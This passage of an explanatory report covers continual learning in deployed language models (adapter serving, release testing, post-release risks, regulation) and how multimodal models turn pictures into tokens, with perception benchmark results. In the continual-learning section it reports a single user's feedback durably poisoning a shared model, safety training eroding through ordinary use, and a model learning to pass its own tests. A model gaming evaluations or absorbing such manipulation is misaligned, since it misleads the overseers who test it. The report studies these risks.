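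Requests from a user with private weights run in a batch of one. The chip then reads only the active weights, but it reads them all to produce a single token, which in this simple model costs about 300 times as much as a token in a full batch. Pope said that not batching can make tokens up to a thousand times as expensive. Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), puts the factor at 100 or more for an individual. A large company could still run its own version efficiently if its staff and agents kept thousands of conversations going at once.

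An adapter changes the sums. Take a model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers, stored at two bytes per weight. A rank-8 adapter on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each layer has

$$32 \times 2 \times 8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 4{,}194{,}304 \text{ weights}$$

| | Full copy for each user | Adapter for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per user | 16 gigabytes | 8.4 megabytes |
| Storage for a million users | 16 petabytes | 8.4 terabytes |
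| Can different users share a batch? | No | Yes |

The size is realistic, since *SPRInG* (2026), a method for personalising language models, needs about 6.2 megabytes per user for its adapter. If each layer of the example model stores eight keys and eight values per token, each 128 numbers long, the adapter takes up no more memory than 64 tokens of conversation.

Users can share a batch because x(W + AB) equals xW + xAB. The server computes xW for everyone, then adds each user's small correction, xAB. *CaraServe* (2024) explains that merging the adapters into the weights would require a separate copy of the model for each adapter. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) served many adapters from a single copy of the model, with 12 times the throughput of the systems available then, and added only 2 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (2023) keeps the adapters in main memory and loads only those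 the current batch needs.

Adapters still complicate serving. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports severe slowdowns when adapters of different ranks run on the same machines, though better scheduling recovers much of the loss. Storage can shrink further if users share most of the extra weights. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) calculates that its shared design would need 151 megabytes for 1,024 users, compared with 18 to 22 gigabytes for two methods that keep a large module for each user. Cost therefore rules out a private copy of a frontier model for most individuals, but it is a weak reason to avoid adapters and no reason to avoid updating one model that everybody uses.

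### What release testing assumes

Before a release, the developer tests a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. The tests measure what the model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it refuses dangerous requests. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper from 2026, call the assumption behind this "temporal and user invariance". If it holds, the same input produces the same range of outputs, with the same probabilities, for every user and on every date. They write the system's behaviour as

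$$y \sim p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

where x is the input, y is the output and z is everything the system has retained by turn t of session s. In a completely frozen system z never changes, so one round of testing covers everybody. Once a system learns, each user's z develops differently, and the test results describe only the starting point.

The paper distinguishes three levels of continual learning. At the first, a system accumulates information during a session and loses it when the session ends. The second adds an external store that lasts across sessions, such as a chatbot's memory or an agent's saved skills. The third changes the system's own parameters.

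Developers can retest a single model after every update, and Cursor runs tests in each five-hour cycle, but separate models for each customer would multiply the work. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at the CoLLAS conference, Stephanie Chan (2025) imagined every Fortune 500 company having a model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. She said that when models become dynamic, "much of AI evaluation and alignment goes out the window". The reinforcement learning that shapes a model's behaviour before release is also too expensive to repeat continually.

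How much testing a model needs depends on its job. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) argues that developers can write tests covering everything a document summariser does, but can't list in advance everything an employee might have to do. Baseten sells hosting for specialised models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that narrow models are the future, but its point about tests is sound.

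Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable, because a model that learns from its test sessions may get better at passing them without behaving any better elsewhere. Chan suggested some methods that might still work under constant updates, such as classifiers that check inputs and outputs during use. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks that a relationship holds even when the right answer changes. For instance, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if the laws change. She thought these methods were probably not sufficient, and nobody had yet applied them to continual learning.

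Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a learning system's behaviour develops. Evaluators would put copies of the system through long simulated histories with ordinary users, hostile users and tasks that the system picks itself. At intervals they would pause the learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. They would then use the records to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will change, so that the developer can intervene early.

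The forecasts might fail for the same reason long-range weather forecasts do, because tiny differences in experience could grow into large differences in behaviour. A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns, and a hundred harmless simulated histories wouldn't rule out a harmful pattern that none of them reached. The paper recommends designing systems to be predictable, for example by limiting how much they can learn before a reset, or by rolling back the learning when the forecasts become unreliable. It reports no experiments of its own, so it's still unclear whether these obstacles are common in practice.

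### What could go wrong after release

The best-documented risk is that learning one thing changes something unrelated. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one text per experiment. After training on a text claiming that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for polluted water, sand and human skin. The probability the model gave the key word before training predicted this spillover, which was common below about one in a thousand and rare above that. Three exposures to a text were enough to produce this pattern. Putting the same text in the context window instead of training on it had a much weaker effect.

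Sun and colleagues also found two ways to limit the damage. Rewriting a text so that it gradually led up to the surprising word cut the spillover by a median of 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and 50% in two other models. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut the spillover by 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text. The researchers don't know why the second method works. The models they tested were also small and are now old.

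Adapters can also affect behavior they weren't trained to change. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained a separate adapter on invented facts for each of 20 users of a 1.2-billion-weight model, and the average loss on unrelated text more than tripled. The visible harm depended on the underlying model. With four stronger, instruction-tuned models, adapters raised the average score on questions that required reasoning about a user's facts, and lowered the score for at most 20% of users.

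Safety training is vulnerable as well, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else. Chan's slides cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could happen gradually to a hypothetical coding assistant. Developers push back when it refuses legitimate requests, the assistant learns that refusing displeases people, and after thousands of conversations it refuses much less often, although nobody attacked it.

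Some users would deliberately attack a model that updated continuously. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user's feedback could lastingly change what a model tells everyone, with little effect on its general test scores. They used models with about 7 billion weights. The risk already exists because developers periodically train new versions on user feedback, but they have time to filter the feedback and test each new version before anyone uses it. Continuous updates would shorten or remove that time.

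Training a shared model on everybody's conversations creates a privacy risk. The model could reveal one customer's information to another, and earlier research has recovered training data from language models. Keeping each user's learning in a separate adapter reduces this risk, but then users don't benefit from each other's experience. Li proposes sharing the general skill of reasoning about personal facts across users, while storing each user's facts in separate slots of a memory table. This takes about 88 kilobytes per user and left the loss on unrelated text unchanged to four decimal places, but it requires a model pretrained with such a table.

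A model could also acquire dangerous abilities that its developer had tried to prevent. One precaution is to remove hazardous material from the pretraining text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this would protect much less if a model could later learn the missing material from its users. Oxford AIGI adds that a coding assistant could learn attack techniques from security researchers doing legitimate work. Both scenarios are hypothetical. The forum post also notes that a developer who can update a model quickly can correct bad behaviour quickly.

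### Rules built around a release date

Many proposals for regulating AI put the checks between training and deployment. Patel's *8 Predictions* argues that this boundary will stop being meaningful if the main model updates every day on millions of work sessions. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to write safety rules into law now, and that governments wanting to test AI should inspect developers every month or quarter.

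Quarterly inspections would leave gaps, since a model on Cursor's schedule would change about 440 times in a quarter. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may move from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again whenever it passes that limit. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned. A law could adopt the limit today, even though the technology is still changing, because a model with fixed weights would never trigger a new evaluation.

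Patel also expects commercial pressure against freezing. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a developer would lose four months of experience through a delay like that, and a competitor with a weaker model could use the time to catch up. Customers would also find it harder to leave, because switching would mean losing everything their model had learned about the organisation. Developers can easily keep weights fixed while live learning brings small gains, but doing so would put them at a commercial disadvantage if it worked well.

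### Changing behaviour with fixed weights

Freezing the weights doesn't keep an agent's behaviour constant, because its stored memories keep changing. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares how models use software tools when they have no memories, neutral memories, or memories of user preferences that could bias them. The preference memories made tool use worse in every model tested, even when they were a small fraction of what the agent retrieved.

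Longer use creates other problems. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a convoluted workaround for a simple software call, saves it as a skill and stops looking for a better one. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents averaged well under 40% at keeping their memories consistent with a changing environment. According to *DriftGuard* (2026), safety filters that check individual prompts and responses largely miss failures that start in an agent's memory. Its method instead scores how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour.

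A bad note in an agent's memory is easier to find and delete than a bad lesson in the model's weights. But a developer who tests an agent with an empty memory learns little about how it will behave after six months of work. Evaluators could fill the memory with invented notes, but according to the forum post, these probably wouldn't reproduce the long chains of cause and effect that build up in real use.

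## How a picture becomes tokens and what is lost

Legg's second gap concerns pictures. For example, models can miscount the lines in his diagram. Frontier developers publish little about how their models process images, but most open models share a design.

Software first cuts the picture into small squares called patches. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers, with three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The vision encoder, a neural network that turns the picture into vectors the language model can read, multiplies each list by a matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid:

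$$z_i = E\,x_i + p_i$$

Here x_i is the patch's pixel values, E is the matrix and p_i is the position vector. Layers of attention then combine information across patches, so the vector for a plain grey patch can reflect that the patch is part of a car door. Next, a projector, usually a small network, converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses for its own tokens. Many models also merge each block of four neighbouring patches into one, which leaves 1,024 image tokens in this example. These go into the context window with the question, and the language model processes both through attention.

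### What the vectors can leave out

The first multiplication doesn't have to lose information, since z_i is usually at least as long as the list of pixel values. Fine detail often disappears before this step, when software shrinks a large picture to fit. If a photograph 4,096 pixels wide shrinks to 1,024, a line three pixels wide becomes narrower than one pixel and fades into the background. Merging patches can lose more, because one vector then represents four times the area.

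Information about position can also be lost. The vector p_i identifies a patch but not where things lie inside it, and the language model receives the grid as a sequence. With 32 merged patches per row, the patch to the right of a given patch is the next token, while the patch below it is 32 tokens later. Many models give every image token a row and column number to preserve the layout, but the language model still has to learn how those numbers relate to "left of" or "touching". Pixel values don't record depth, so the encoder has to infer it from cues such as perspective, and will keep the result only if its training rewarded doing so.

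Many encoders learned from captioned pictures, using a method called CLIP. It produces one vector v for each picture and one vector t for each caption, and trains on

$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

where sim measures how similar two vectors are, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. The loss is low when a picture's vector is much closer to its own caption than to the others. A caption such as "a red car and a blue car on a street" rewards the encoder for recognising cars and colours. Captions rarely mention which car is longer or how many lines meet at a point, so an encoder that ignored those details would do almost as well.

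Two pictures that differ only in such details can therefore end up with nearly the same vector. *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test built from these "CLIP-blind" pairs, which look clearly different to a person. The cause is the training goal, not the use of patches. An encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture must represent edges and shapes. Developers can also keep training a CLIP encoder together with the language model.

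### Counting the lines at a node

Suppose Legg's diagram fills the 1,024-pixel picture and we ask how many lines leave node C. Two lines that leave it at an angle of 10 degrees are about 9 pixels apart at a distance of 50 pixels from the node, and about 17 pixels apart at 100. Close to the node, both lines can fall in the same patch, and the patch's vector has to encode whether it contains two thin lines or one thick one. Farther out, they are in different patches, but other lines that never reach the node may be nearby. A reliable count requires following each line inwards to the node and keeping track of which ones have already been counted.

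People do this by moving their eyes, and each movement gives them a sharper view of a new spot. A standard multimodal model encodes the picture once. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Exam for Active Observers* that the model can still look repeatedly, by attending to different image tokens as it writes out its reasoning. It could write steps such as "C to A, C to F" and keep the tally in its text. But it returns to the same vectors each time, so if the encoder has blurred two lines into one, rereading won't separate them.

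Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 pictures covering 17 tasks, to test whether models look at a picture repeatedly in practice. A program first draws the geometry, so the correct answer is known exactly. An image generator then redraws it to look like a photograph, for example by turning tangled loops into ropes on driftwood. Positions and shapes are random, which makes them hard to describe briefly.

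Two of the tasks resemble Legg's diagram. In one, the model counts the enclosed areas in a drawing of nodes and lines, and in the other it counts the drawing's separate connected pieces. Six models made 30 attempts at each task and got three right on the first and two on the second. Three people got nearly all of them right.

GPT-5.5 scored highest of the models on the whole benchmark, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The human participants averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. GPT-5.5 got only nine answers right, so its score has an uncertainty range of about 6% to 19%, but even the top of that range is far below the human average.

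Some of the tasks involve following a path and listing what it passes. In 18 runs, the models never completed a path and usually lost it within the first one or two steps. An exact answer requires at least six correct steps, but the models failed too early for small errors to have added up. When counting objects, they missed a larger share as the picture got more crowded. When comparing two panels, some models almost always answered that nothing had changed.

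Longer reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning, whether or not it had the picture. With the picture, its score rose to 10.6% at the highest reasoning setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much.

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests before GPT-6 and Gemini 4 came out, and line tracing has since improved a great deal. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a November benchmark from ByteDance, includes 25 line-tracing questions and allows each model three tries. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28% of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. The pictures differ from those in ActiveVision, so the result doesn't show how Astra would do on that test, but it makes a permanent inability to trace lines unlikely.

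### Telling perception from reasoning

A wrong count could mean that the encoder lost a line, that the language model failed to use what the encoder supplied, or that the model detected every line but added them up wrongly. Each problem would need a different fix.

One way to isolate perception is to ask questions that need almost no reasoning. To build *PerceptionBench*, a benchmark from the Chinese lab Moonshot, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified where frontier models first went wrong on 42 existing benchmarks. They grouped the perceptual errors under ten abilities, such as counting, judging depth and reading text, and wrote 3,000 short questions that each test only one ability. None of the sixteen models tested reached 60%.

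The four leading models had similar overall scores but different weaknesses. Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, reprint the leaderboard from September:

| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating things | 76.7% | 70.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Counting | 62.4% | 59.7% | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| Depth | 55.5% | 52.4% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
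| Reading text | 54.9% | 61.2% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Avoiding perceptual hallucination | 26.9% | 41.7% | 45.0% | 40.6% |
| Overall | 59.7% | 58.5% | 57.2% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the sixteen models at locating things and tied for worst at avoiding hallucination. A limit on how much an encoder can take in wouldn't produce that pattern by itself. Training must also affect what a model does when the visual evidence is weak.

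A wrong answer to a simple question still doesn't show which part of the model failed. In one example from Su and colleagues, a comic-book speech bubble contains the nonsense word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries, and three other models made the same mistake. The encoder may have blurred the letters, or the language model may have received them correctly and replaced them with a likelier word.

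Probing can help decide between these. Researchers freeze the encoder and train a very simple model, often a single layer, to predict some property from its vectors. If the simple model can identify the letters, or the number of lines at a node, the encoder preserved that information in a usable form, and the fault lies later in the system. If it can't, the information may be missing, or it may be in a form too complex for the simple model to extract.

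Yao and colleagues didn't probe the encoder, but they froze it and the projector in a 27-billion-weight Qwen model and trained only the language model, which could also request close-up crops of the picture. A round of reinforcement learning raised the model's PerceptionBench score by 7.1 points over an earlier version that already used crops. At least part of the original failure was therefore in how the language model gathered and used visual information.

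Their other result points to a loss in encoding. The model scored 52.2% with crops at their original size, and about 7.5 points more when software enlarged them by up to four times in each direction. Enlarging a crop adds no information about the scene, but it spreads the same pixels over more patches, so the encoder had evidently lost some usable detail at the smaller size. The comparison may slightly favour the enlarged crops, because the researchers tested the smaller ones by substituting them into records of runs that had used the enlarged ones.

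*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) examines what happens when a model has an accurate description of the picture. It contains 1,391 visual puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. For 209 of them, a subset called DiagVRIQ, people checked and corrected a written description that covered everything relevant without giving away the rule or the answer. Each model first described the puzzle as if to someone who couldn't see it, then tried to solve it. A judge model compared its description with the checked one.

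If D stands for a correct description and A for a correct answer, then

$$P(A) = P(D)\,P(A\mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(A\mid \text{not } D)$$

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report every quantity needed to work out the last term, which fills the final column here:

| Model | Correct answers | Correct descriptions | Accuracy after a correct description | Accuracy after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
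| LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion weights) | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 88% |

When GPT-4o described a picture incorrectly, it nearly always answered incorrectly too, although there were only 16 such cases. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered equally well whether or not their descriptions were labeled correct. They may have used visual information that their descriptions left out or got wrong. Some of the descriptions may also have been fine, since the judge disagreed with human annotators on 6% to 8% of the labels for these two models. The newest models' descriptions of a picture are therefore a poor guide to what they perceive. The errors that followed correct descriptions, about 9% to 12% of cases for the three strongest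 models, look more like failures of reasoning.

In another experiment, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave the models the checked description along with the picture. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on puzzles about continuing a sequence rose from 38.3% to 66.7%, which means many of its errors on those puzzles had come from perception. GPT-4o gained only 2 to 6 points and still got 10% to 17% of the puzzles wrong. The researchers didn't repeat this with Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

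This method works only when a description can replace the picture. The researchers left out puzzles about rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes because no description could capture them without losing detail or hinting at the answer. Those puzzles show some of the largest gaps between models and people. On abstract three-dimensional puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.8% at high reasoning effort, while people scored 85%.

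A model can also misread a picture and still answer correctly. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solved 150 diagram puzzles, and found that 29% of its correct answers involved misreading something in the picture. The paper also found that reasoning step by step could hurt on complex visual tasks, apparently because the model turned the picture into text and lost information. A model that wrote "several lines leave C" and then reasoned from that sentence would lose information in the same way.

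### Why scores range from 10% to 98%

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on 544 easy questions, 316 of which include a picture. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try.

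A stricter score gives the probability that a model would be right four times in a row on all four variants. If it answers variant j correctly c_j times out of six, its score for the family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that gets one of the 24 answers wrong still scores 95.8% on single tries. But for the variant with the wrong answer, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers are all correct, so the model's score for the family falls from 1 to a third. On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, Gemini 4 Neon 85.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%.

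Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models tested, sort all the models' wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%), and more than half of the wrong counts were off by one or had a single wrong element. A second judge model put the perceptual share at 72%. These shares partly reflect the mix of questions, since 58% include a picture, but they still imply that the average picture question produced at least about twice as many wrong answers as the average text question.

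When Gemini 4 Carbon went from high to low reasoning effort, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3.1 on visual ones. If careless reasoning had caused most of the visual errors, lowering the effort should have produced many more of them.

In a separate set of 8,573 failures by 24 models, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% to errors in perception, 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show directly, and 5% to abstract reasoning. Its questions depend more on interpreting a scene, such as judging what someone intends to do, so a larger share of inference errors is to be expected.

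The best results on these benchmarks are far apart:

| Benchmark | Best model tested | Score | People | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVision | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% | The exact answer in one try |
| PerceptionBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | – | A correct short answer |
| HumanSightBench | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | All three annotators had to be right | One correct answer in three tries |
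| VRIQ, abstract puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 90.3% | The right option in one try |
| VRIQ, natural images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.2% | 97.7% | The right option in one try |
| Humanity's First Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 90.8%, on a quarter of the questions | A correct answer in one try |

The age of the models explains only part of the spread. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam with one try at each question and 65.6% on HumanSightBench with three, so the difference must come mainly from the questions. The answer to the mug question is 4. One of HumanSightBench's counting questions asks how many rings exactly match the colour of a marked one. The answer is 106, and Astra answered 56, 78 and 121. Neither question needs special knowledge, but the second requires keeping track of more than a hundred similar objects.

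The way questions were selected also raises some scores and lowers others. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had failed, then tested mostly newer models, which no longer had many of those weaknesses. PerceptionBench was based on the failures of frontier models and tested models from the same generation or close to it. Su and colleagues removed questions that were already easy for models. None of these scores estimates how often a model misreads an ordinary picture.

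The human figures also need careful interpretation. Kelly and colleagues first discarded any question that fewer than three of four people had solved. Individual people answered 90.8% of the remaining questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved. But each person answered only one variant, once, so nobody knows how people would do on the stricter score. People and models also found different things hard, which is another example of Moravec's paradox. On the full set of questions, people did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical ones (76%), whereas models scored 83% and 98% respectively.

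Comparing successive models on the same test avoids most of these difficulties. On the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, the stricter score rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2. Such large gains between versions suggest a problem of scale or data, although the companies may also have changed their encoders. Models do worse at counting in crowded pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.7% of HumanSightBench's counting questions and GPT-6 Astra solved 27.5%, the best result of any model tested.

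## Judging size and distance in a flat picture

Legg's two cars require no counting and no fine detail, only an allowance for distance. The geometry behind that allowance is linear perspective, the system by which a flat picture shows depth. In a simple camera, an upright object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where f is the focal length, given here in pixels. With f = 1,000, a red car 1.5 m high at 10 m appears 150 pixels tall, and a blue car 1.8 m high at 20 m appears 90. The blue car is really the taller one, but the red car takes up more of the picture.

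Someone who knew the distances could multiply them back in, but a photograph doesn't supply them. The ground can take their place. If the camera is level and at height e above flat ground, the base of an object at distance Z appears

$$d = \frac{fe}{Z}$$

pixels below the horizon. For a camera at 1.6 m, roughly a standing person's eye height, the red car's wheels are 160 pixels below the horizon and the blue car's are 80. Dividing the first equation by the second gives h/d = H/e, and both the focal length and the distance drop out. The ratio is 150/160 = 0.94 for the red car and 90/80 = 1.13 for the blue one, so the blue car is 1.2 times as tall. Here a viewer could even skip the division, because the horizon passes through everything at eye height. The red car's roof is 10 pixels below it, and the blue car's is 10 pixels above.

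### Depth cues and what they assume

If hills or buildings hide the horizon, straight edges can show where it is. A point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears at (fX/Z, fY/Z) in the picture. As a line runs off in the direction (a, b, c), its image approaches the point (fa/c, fb/c), wherever the line started. Parallel lines share a direction, so their images approach the same point, called the vanishing point. Level lines have b = 0, so their vanishing points lie on the horizon. Extending the two kerbs of a straight, level road until they meet therefore shows how high the horizon is in the picture.

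*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) lists nine depth cues from the psychology literature. Besides linear perspective and height in the picture, the list includes near objects hiding far ones, similar objects looking smaller with distance, and surface texture looking finer with distance. The other four cues are shadows, haze, blur and the known size of familiar objects.

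Each of these cues depends on an assumption about the scene. In the first equation, only the ratio of height to distance matters, so a toy car 15 cm high at 1 m would also appear 150 pixels tall. The horizon method avoids this problem only if both cars stand on the same level ground. The image of the blue car could also come from a car 0.9 m high on a platform 0.8 m high, 10 m away. Its wheels would still be 80 pixels below the horizon and its roof 10 pixels above, but the red car would be taller.

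Training can't enable a model to recover depth information that a picture doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues made some pictures with no depth cues by enlarging a farther object so that it seemed level with its neighbours. Twelve multimodal models correctly classified the object as nearer or farther 48.7% of the time, and a network built to estimate depth did so 51.8% of the time. Guessing gives 50%. This limit is fundamental, but people have it too, so it can't keep a model below Legg's standard.

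Size illusions work because people judge size using assumptions that are usually true. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across a pair of converging lines. The bar where the lines are closer together looks longer, as it would have to be if the lines were railway tracks running into the distance. Shepard's tables are two identical parallelograms drawn as tabletops. One seems longer and narrower because people see its long side as extending away from them.

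### What MMPerspective tested

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MMPerspective*, tested 43 models on the geometry itself. The benchmark has ten tasks, with 2,711 images and 5,083 multiple-choice questions. Nine of the tasks measure accuracy, and the best scores varied widely:

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area without lens distortion | 90.9% | InternVL3-38B |
| Name the type of perspective | 82.0% | GPT-4o |
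| Tell whether the camera points up, down or level | 75.9% | LLaVA-OV-72B |
| Locate a vanishing point | 69.2% | Gemini 2 Flash |
| Count the vanishing points | 68.4% | Eagle-X4-8B |
| Tell whether two lines are parallel, perpendicular or intersecting in space | 57.6% | InternVL3-78B |
| Work out where a vanishing point outside the picture lies | 56.8% | InternVL3-38B |
| Pick out the horizon from several lines | 49.6% | Gemini 2 Flash |
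| Spot how the perspective changed between two pictures | 44.1% | InternVL2.5-38B |

The models did best when they could recognise a familiar kind of picture, and worse when they had to work out how its lines were related. The horizon result matters most for the two cars, because a model that picks the wrong line half the time can't reliably use the ratio method. It could still judge size by other cues.

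Larger models did better. Overall accuracy correlated more strongly with total model size (0.81) than with the size of the vision encoder (0.51). But most of the encoders had between 300 and 500 million weights, so the test gave little evidence about much larger ones. Accuracy also rose more slowly at the largest model sizes. InternVL3 scored 25.0% with 1 billion weights and 51.1% with 38 billion, but only 52.9% with 78 billion.

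For the tenth task, Tang and colleagues cropped, flipped or masked pictures without changing the perspective. A model passed a test only if it answered correctly on the original and every altered version. InternVL3-38B passed 9.1% of these tests, GPT-4o 49.9% and Eagle-X4-8B, the best, 55.3%. Many of InternVL3-38B's correct answers evidently depended on details unrelated to perspective. High scores are harder to interpret because the right answer is the same for every version, so a model that favours one answer passes whenever that answer is right. This may be how a model with only 2 billion weights reached 46.5%.

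### Whether newer models allow for distance

Size constancy is psychologists' term for the ability to allow for distance when judging size. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested it in about 150 models, which scored 58% on average. The trend line rose by 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. If that trend continued, scores would reach 90% at about 3 trillion weights. But size accounted for only 31% of the variation between models, so how developers built and trained them must have mattered a lot.

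In November 2026, *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested newer models on something close to Legg's question. Dan rendered scenes of coloured blocks, balls, cylinders and cones standing on a grey floor, and chose the questions so that the picture was misleading in exactly half of them. For example, when the question was which of two objects was taller, the one that was taller in pixels was the right answer only half the time. A model that compared pixels would score 50%, while one that allowed fully for distance should do about equally well whether or not the picture was misleading.

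Claude Opus 5.5 came close to this. Its accuracy in the two halves differed by at most 7 points on any of four sets of height questions. On the medium-difficulty set, the difference was 17 points for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with a margin of error of about 15. So at least one frontier model can make the kind of judgement needed for the two cars, although coloured blocks on a bare floor are simpler than a street.

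All three models had more trouble judging whether an object would fit through a gap between two others. In one scene, the gap is 60 pixels wide and a pink cube is 132, but the cube is much nearer the camera. Measured on the floor, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube 1.12. All three models said that the cube wouldn't fit. On questions of medium difficulty they were right 90% to 100% of the time when the picture gave the correct impression, but much less often when it misled them:

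| | Object looks narrow enough but doesn't fit | Object looks too wide but fits |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon method | 93% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 57% |

The first row comes from a simple program that scales each width by its distance below the horizon, like the calculation for the two cars. It fails in the last column because most of those gaps extend away from the camera. In the picture from the earlier example, two posts 2 m apart, side by side at a distance of 10 m, are 200 pixels apart. If one stands directly behind the other, at 12 m, their bases are only 27 pixels apart. The program can't correct for this, but Opus 5.5 did about half the time. GPT-5.5 had trouble even with the cases that the program solves.

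The models knew what "fits" means. When Dan gave them the objects' positions on the floor as numbers, with a definition of each relation, they answered 99% to 100% of all the questions correctly. They had trouble working out the layout from the picture. More reasoning helped, and at high effort the gap between the two halves in Opus 5.5's accuracy on the fitting questions fell from 32 points to 10.

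Dan also had the models draw each scene from above. The drawings mostly put the objects in the right order of depth but squeezed the distances between them. On a scale where 0 means copying the squeezed depth from the picture and 1 means recovering the true layout, the scores on the medium scenes were −0.01 for GPT-5.5, 0.07 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 0.60 for Opus 5.5. People squeeze depth too, and Dan puts them near 0.5, based on an older experiment in which people judged the shapes of objects on real ground with one eye. The comparison is loose because nobody has tested people on Dan's pictures, but people don't recover depth perfectly either.

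Models do much better with photographs, partly because the obvious cues are usually right. On 600 photographs from the CV-Bench benchmark, the same three models correctly identified the nearer of two objects 95% to 98% of the time. In 88 of the photographs, the farther object was lower in the frame, which is unusual. The models still judged about 77% to 90% of those photographs correctly, but they accounted for 60% to 82% of each model's errors.

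### Depth information that models don't use

Smaller open models follow such cues much more closely. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested eleven of them on rendered scenes in which either apparent size or vertical position in the picture pointed to the wrong object. When vertical position was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B identified the nearer object only 42.8% of the time, and one LLaVA model did so only 7.4% of the time. Both cues are right more often than not in ordinary photographs. In a collection of indoor photographs, the lower of two objects was nearer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, and the larger-looking object was nearer in 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in apparent size.

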